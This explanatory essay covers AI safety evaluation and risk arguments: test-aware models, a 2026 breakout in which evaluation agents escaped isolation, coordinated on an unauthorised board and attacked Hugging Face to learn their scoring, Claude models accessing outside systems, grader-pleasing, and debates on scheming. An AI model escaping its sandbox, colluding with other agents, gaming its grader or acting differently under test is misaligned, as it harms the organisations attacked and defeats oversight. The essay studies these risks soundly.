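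XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. The drop from 39% to 3.1% can't settle this, since we would expect a drop in either case.

AISI had faced the same difficulty with two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that recognizing the test had changed their behavior.

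### How developers respond

Developers try to make tests harder for models to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can give a test away. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. But telling agents that they are being monitored can also change their behaviour; OpenAI found that they wrote much less reasoning.

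Researchers can also interfere with a model's recognition that it is being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for signs of unspoken test awareness in a model's activations, suppressed them and studied whether its behaviour changed. This addresses the right quantity, *r_u* − *r_s*, if the researchers can find every form that suspicion takes, but the limits of interpretability audits make that doubtful.

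Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, it would be harmless for the model to recognise a test. But confirming that the training had worked would require comparing the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, so Anthropic still needs the measurement that cheema asks for.

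### The break-in at Hugging Face

Safety claims can also fail because of something nobody tested. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many AI agents, expecting each to work separately inside an isolated environment. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of isolation through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

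In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Apollo Research and OpenAI had already reported, in the same month, that reinforcement learning made versions of o3 more inclined to please their grader, which pointed to the motive. But those experiments measured coding style and honesty in one model at a time. A developer could have concluded from them that agents might try to learn their score, but not that hundreds would cooperate to do so. Results for a single agent don't predict what many agents will do once they can communicate. The isolation was also a safeguard, and it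 failed while someone was relying on it to study dangerous abilities.

The incident prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own transcripts, and it found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts and that a fourth case, from January, turned up in August.

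In all four cases, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious. That is considerable reassurance, though it depends on one Claude model recognising the misbehaviour of others.

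In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for previous models. By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it had raised its rating from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after these incidents. The change therefore came more from accidents during the tests than from their planned results.

### What outside reviewers found

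METR also reviews risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The claim may have been correct, but models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied primarily on an opinion survey of 16 of its own staff. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

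Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. But he thinks such ratings are ultimately a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by judgement whether the new model has crossed a line. He adds that most of these decisions have been good. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also praises the company for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts.

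One of those facts bears on Claim 7, which requires the company to have thought of enough ways for harm to arise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February assessment had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models. The company found no clearly concerning misuse there, but it changed its February rating from very low to low, partly because one overlooked gap makes others more likely. This gap concerned misuse rather than misalignment, but a list of misalignment risks can be incomplete in the same way.

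Developers also decide whether to submit their models for outside testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), although AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

### What safety engineers would want

Bloomfield and Rushby criticised the whole approach in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worried that AI developers draw system boundaries too narrowly, don't specify a tolerable level of risk, and use methods that lack a theory capable of assuring behaviour.

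The events of 2026 support their view of where to draw the system's boundaries. The failures involved a message board, an evaluation partner's network settings and a contractor platform, none of which is part of a model. An engineer who treated the test laboratory as part of the system would also have had to write a safety claim for it.

They are also right that "low" does not specify a tolerable rate, so it is unclear how many catastrophes per year would prove the rating wrong. Anthropic could fairly reply that a number would be false precision, but without one, regulators can't compare the rating with the thresholds they apply to aircraft.

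Putting numbers on the argument would also show how much confidence it needs. Under the calculation that Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied to safety cases, 95% confidence in each of the eight claims would give only 66% confidence in all of them together. The argument depends less on every claim being true than that calculation assumes, because some claims back each other up. For example, if severe hidden misalignment were present, the safeguards in Claim 6 might still contain it.

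The missing theory is harder to supply. An engineer who certifies flight software can explain why passing a test should predict how the software performs on the next flight. Anthropic would need a comparable reason to think that Mythos 5.2 behaves the same way when it doesn't identify a situation as a possible test. For now, the company has to look for that reason mostly by running more tests.

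## If deep learning is poorly understood, does it follow that it is dangerous?

Some people conclude from the lack of theory that nobody can make deep learning systems safe until a theory exists. Others conclude that the systems are dangerous. Either conclusion could be true without the other. The history of older technologies is good evidence about whether safety requires theory. Whether the systems are dangerous depends on what training is likely to produce.

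### Alchemy and the steam engine

The best-known dispute about theory took place in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher accepting an award there, told the audience that machine learning had become "alchemy". Alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy and glass-making, but they believed they could turn base metals into gold. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as writing that "alchemy is fine" for photo-sharing services, but he thought trial and error was a poor basis for systems that govern healthcare and influence elections.

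Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before the theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before the aerodynamics of flight. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training would converge, although it worked in practice. LeCun compared abandoning them to searching for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

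*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, partly defends studying what is easiest to analyze. Someone who wants to understand a subject, and not just find one particular answer, can sensibly start with the easiest cases, as theorists do when they study linear networks.

The disagreement then shrank. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that researchers could teach each other. He said that the problem was not a lack of theory and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He and colleagues later proposed deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked. LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, just as no general formula describes how three bodies that attract one another move. Good predictions may still be possible, since engineers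 calculate the paths of spacecraft step by step without such a formula.

LeCun's examples show that people can invent a machine without a theory of it, but they don't show that the machine was safe.

### What made boilers, aircraft and medicines safer

Physicists had worked out the main laws of thermodynamics by about 1850, but boilers kept exploding. A boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people on the Mississippi in 1865, and another at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 in 1905.

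Thermodynamics limits how much work an engine can get from heat. To keep a boiler from bursting, an engineer needs something much simpler, the stress in its wall:

$$\sigma = \frac{pr}{t}$$

Here *p* is the steam pressure, *r* the boiler's radius and *t* the thickness of the wall. At a pressure of 0.8 megapascals, the wall of a boiler with a radius of 0.9 metres and a thickness of 12 millimetres is under a stress of 60 megapascals. Steel of the time broke at about 380 megapascals, so the wall was about six times as strong as it had to be, ignoring the weaker joints.

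Massachusetts adopted construction rules after the Brockton disaster, and in 1914 American mechanical engineers completed a national code that required a wide safety margin. Inspectors tested boilers by filling them with cold water at more than the working pressure. Water stores far less energy than steam, so a boiler that failed the test leaked or cracked instead of exploding. Boilers became safer because engineers understood how they failed and could safely test them for weaknesses.

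LeCun is roughly right that aircraft came before the theory that explained them. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years before engineers had a practical theory of wings. But in 1901 they had tested about 200 miniature wings in a home-made wind tunnel, the kind of simple experiment Rahimi wanted. Early crashes also killed few people at a time and left wreckage to examine. In 1908 a propeller cracked on a plane Orville Wright was flying. Wright survived, but his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane crash.

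Larger aircraft had worse accidents, but engineers could still reproduce many of the failures. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet jets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights, until metal fatigue split it after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The manufacturer's own test section had lasted more than 16,000 pressure cycles, but engineers had already overloaded it, which strengthened the metal around its weak points and unintentionally made it tougher than the aircraft that people flew in.

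Medicines would have been a better example for LeCun. Patients took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Medicines became safer mainly because the law began to require evidence about their effects. In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in a poisonous solvent without testing whether the mixture was toxic, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, a 1962 law also required well-controlled studies of whether a drug works.

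In a controlled trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug, even if nobody knows how it works. Injuries from bad drugs were often permanent, but regulators could withdraw the drug and other manufacturers could learn from it. Trials also predict how a drug will work in ordinary use, because its chemistry is the same in both settings. Developers can't assume that a language model will behave the same way in testing and in use, because it may recognise a test.

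A technology can be made safe without a theory of why it works. People made boilers and other technologies safer by using simpler knowledge of how they fail, and by learning from failures that society could survive and investigate. Robotaxis and ordinary chatbots fit this pattern fairly well. But nobody has a formula for AI deception comparable to those engineers use for boilers, and if an AI system could cause a catastrophe, society might not get to learn from the failure.

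### From "grown" to "everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares think ignorance of how AI works makes a catastrophe almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. In their book, they contrast crafting something, which requires knowing how it works, with growing it. According to a review by Mind Matters (2025), they hold that whoever grows a thing has lost control over what it becomes. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* adds that AIs violate many of the usual assumptions about human inventions.

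The full argument needs several more premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and don't know what computations result.
2. Many different aims would lead to good behaviour in training, so good behaviour doesn't reveal which aim a system has.
3. Most of those aims would conflict with human interests once the system had new options.
4. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
5. A system far more capable than people would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing such an aim.
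6. Nobody would get a second try.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, supports the fourth premise by noting that once people automate a computational task, computers generally do it far better and faster than humans.

Only the first two premises are directly about how well people understand deep learning, and the evidence for them is fairly good. The program in the coin game, for instance, could have learned either of two goals that earned the same reward. Someone could accept both premises and still reject the others, because not knowing a system's aims means they could be terrible but doesn't make it likely that they are.

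Yudkowsky and Soares support the third premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet it produced humans who like sex and use contraception. An AI could similarly behave well until it becomes able to get what it wants in another way.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, criticizes the book for not presenting a testable theory. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, prefers to compare people training an AI to a person's innate reward system, which shapes the brain directly during life and reliably produces empathy and parental instincts. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, replies that nobody knows how the relevant human drives work, so their simplicity is little comfort.

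Both analogies show that an outcome is possible. Neither can establish how likely it is for a language model.

### Does counting bad outcomes make them likely?

The third premise is often defended with a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that far more possible goals are incompatible with human survival than compatible with it, so a superintelligent AI will probably have a deadly one.

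Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize Joe Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, which is about *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. In his version, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, while an honest model needs a fairly specific one to earn a high reward, so there are more possible schemers than honest models that do well in training.

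Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10 to the power 430 million ways to assign answers to problems. Almost all of the assignments that fit the 992 examples get nearly every other problem wrong. If all the assignments that fit were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a new problem right, but real networks do vastly better.

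Networks can fit their training data and still fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and co-workers deliberately trained classifiers to do this, and the resulting networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training somehow avoids such networks, so the number that could exist is a poor guide to how often training produces one.

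Belrose and Pope object to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that outcomes are equally likely unless we have a reason to favour some of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. If the two possibilities are that an AI schemes or doesn't, the chance of scheming is 50%, but if each goal an AI could have is a separate possibility, the chance is close to 100%. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

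Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing else should think it quite likely that Bob ate Chinese food. If Bob also went golfing the week before, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, that shows that counting failed once but reveals little about his taste in food. Likewise, the fact that training favours solutions that generalise is reassuring about schemers only if schemers lack the property it favours. A schemer can be consistent, pursuing the same goal in training and afterwards.

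Another commenter suggested that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers spent years developing regularisation, and that the first models able to scheme might do so by default. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a network generalised well without the usual regularisation, which counts against the first claim.

Evan Hubinger said that the essay makes a basic mathematical mistake about counting and simplicity. One weakness is that it counts functions, whereas training searches through settings of the weights. Many settings can give the same function, and Wilson argues that solutions that generalise occupy far more of the space. Counting weight settings therefore might not predict overfitting. But applying this better method to schemers would require knowing how much of the space they occupy and how training moves through it, and nobody has measured either.

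Belrose and Pope are right that a raw count proves almost nothing about what is likely, but their 0.1% estimate does not follow from that. Rejecting a bad argument for a high probability leaves the probability unknown, and a low estimate needs evidence too. Matthew Barnett, who agreed with much of the essay, made this objection and pointed to a more plausible danger, that training might reward scheming.

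### Does access to the weights give control?

Belrose also argues for optimism on the grounds that a neural network is a "white box", meaning that developers can read every weight and calculate how to change it. Parents and teachers can't do this with a brain, so it is a "black box" that they can influence only by rewarding, punishing and setting an example. According to Belrose, gradient descent would almost surely reduce the likelihood of a secret plan to kill people, since such a plan takes up capacity without improving the model's score.

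A two-weight model shows when this works. Suppose its output is *wx* + *vz*, where *z* is 1 only in a situation that never occurs during training, such as the year 2032. The gradient of the squared error with respect to *v* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2z\,(wx+vz-\text{target})$$

Whenever *z* is 0, this gradient is 0 too. Training never changes *v*, however harmful its effect would be in 2032.

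Belrose can reply that training tends to favour simple solutions. Developers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies *v* by 0.9999, 100,000 steps reduce it to about 0.005% of its original size. That solves the problem in the toy model, where nothing else depends on *v*. In a large network, the weights behind a bad disposition may also help the network perform well in training, and training would then maintain them.

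Belrose's "white box" argument requires only that developers can optimise the network, although people often take the term to mean that developers understand it. Byrnes suggests dropping the term. Developers can adjust every weight of a language model, but it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it answered "apple" instead of "banana", whereas aircraft designers could soon explain why a plane pitches to the left. Even very small networks can be hard to interpret fully, including some in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

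### What later findings show

Since these essays appeared, researchers have found models with tendencies that nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code led to malicious behavior well beyond coding, and the versions of o3 that became more inclined to please their grader. They can also cite Google's accidental experiment against Belrose's account of gradient descent, because a penalty in that experiment made shortcuts less visible without making them rarer.

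Optimists can point out that none of these tendencies looks like a goal picked at random from all possible goals. Models that please graders are doing something that training rewarded, and the malicious coding assistant acted like a type of character common in human writing. Developers have also reduced some bad tendencies, for example by giving an innocent reason for the insecure code.

This evidence suggests that training does have strong biases, as Belrose and Pope said, but that some of them are bad. This supports the critics' case against the book's third premise, because aims with a recognisable origin are easier to anticipate and correct than arbitrary ones. However, the evidence does not support a figure as low as 0.1%. No one has shown that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had a hidden long-term goal, so they may not count as schemers, but their apparent interest in how they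 were scored fits Barnett's warning about what training might reward.

None of these findings can test the claim that a far more capable system would kill everyone. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, goes further and infers from the unpredictability of language models that alignment is not a feasible safety goal. That conclusion also rests on a lack of knowledge, since no one has shown that alignment is impossible.

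### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, think that a model's internals are often the wrong focus for debates about safety. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline with a link to a malicious website. The model that writes the message has no access to the website, so it could reliably avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are better defences because they work where the attack happens.

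If this is right, perfect knowledge of the network would not make it safe, because the information that distinguishes a harmful use from an innocent one is outside the network. Similarly, if a student asks for help without mentioning that it is for homework, understanding the network would not reveal that.

But the essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They also accept exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional engineers assess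 "downstream" safety, such as how a car copes with particular roads and weather, while work on the most capable models usually concerns "upstream" safety, such as whether a model could evade human control.

Understanding also matters when a model is put to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Someone who knew what the tool relied on could have spotted the flaw before any hospital bought it.

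Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out the wider position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want many defences against AI risks, alignment being only one, and call for making society's resilience central.

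This strategy resembles what worked for medicines, where regulators could withdraw a bad product and learn from it. It depends on having time to respond. Belrose, an optimist about alignment, thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in ability, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky also thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. They disagree about how likely people are to face that situation.

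The evidence on speed is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. But METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research more than the company's August report had suggested. Both findings may be right, because AI could speed up research considerably without being able to write a good paper on its own.

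### Who has to prove what?

Saying that nobody has shown a system to be safe is different from saying that somebody has shown it to be unsafe. An untested drug has not been shown to be safe, whereas thalidomide has been shown to cause harm. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes two OpenAI researchers who made both kinds of claim in 2023. They wrote that they had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, which means that nobody had shown it to be safe. They also predicted that their existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, a forecast of failure that needs its own evidence.

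A decision still has to be made while the evidence is incomplete. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a disaster if developers go ahead now, *p*₁ the chance if they first wait for more evidence or better safeguards, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$(p_0-p_1)\,L > C$$

The invented figures below show how much the required reduction in risk depends on the stakes.

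| Decision | Loss compared with the cost of waiting | Reduction in risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Release an app that sorts photographs | 2 times | 50 percentage points |
| Sell a driverless tractor | 1,000 times | 0.1 percentage points |
| Build something that might end civilisation | 10 million times | 0.00001 percentage points |

If people can undo the harm, *L* is small and an early failure supplies some of the missing evidence, so it is reasonable to let developers go ahead until someone shows a problem. If the harm is enormous and permanent, even a slight reduction in risk can justify waiting, so the developer should have to supply evidence of safety first. American drug law shifted the burden of proof toward manufacturers after the deaths of 1937.

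Belrose puts the burden of proof on those who want to halt AI research, because governments don't pause most new technologies. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* puts it on anyone who claims that people can align a superintelligence. Belrose's precedent comes from technologies whose failures people could survive, so it is a weak guide to one that might kill everyone.

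Belrose's stronger argument is that waiting could increase the risk. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on weaker models. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years, and AI could improve very suddenly when the pause ended. Belrose also fears that a government powerful enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny. If waiting did increase the risk, *p*₁ would be larger than *p*₀ in the formula, and no value of *L* would justify waiting. Because a pause can also have irreversible effects, its supporters should provide some evidence too.

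This also explains how optimists can oppose a pause without claiming that anyone has shown AI to be safe. According to Byrnes, Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, a risk no aircraft regulator would accept. Their case against a pause depends on whether a pause would reduce that 1%.

A person can favour caution without being as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes most people in AI safety, including its author, as "uncertain and confused". For someone that uncertain, the size of the possible loss may be reason enough to demand more evidence.

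The amount of evidence needed can also depend on how the same model is used. A company needs little evidence before letting a model suggest photo captions, because a user can delete a bad one. It would need far more before letting the model train its successors unsupervised, because a flaw could pass into every later model before anyone noticed.
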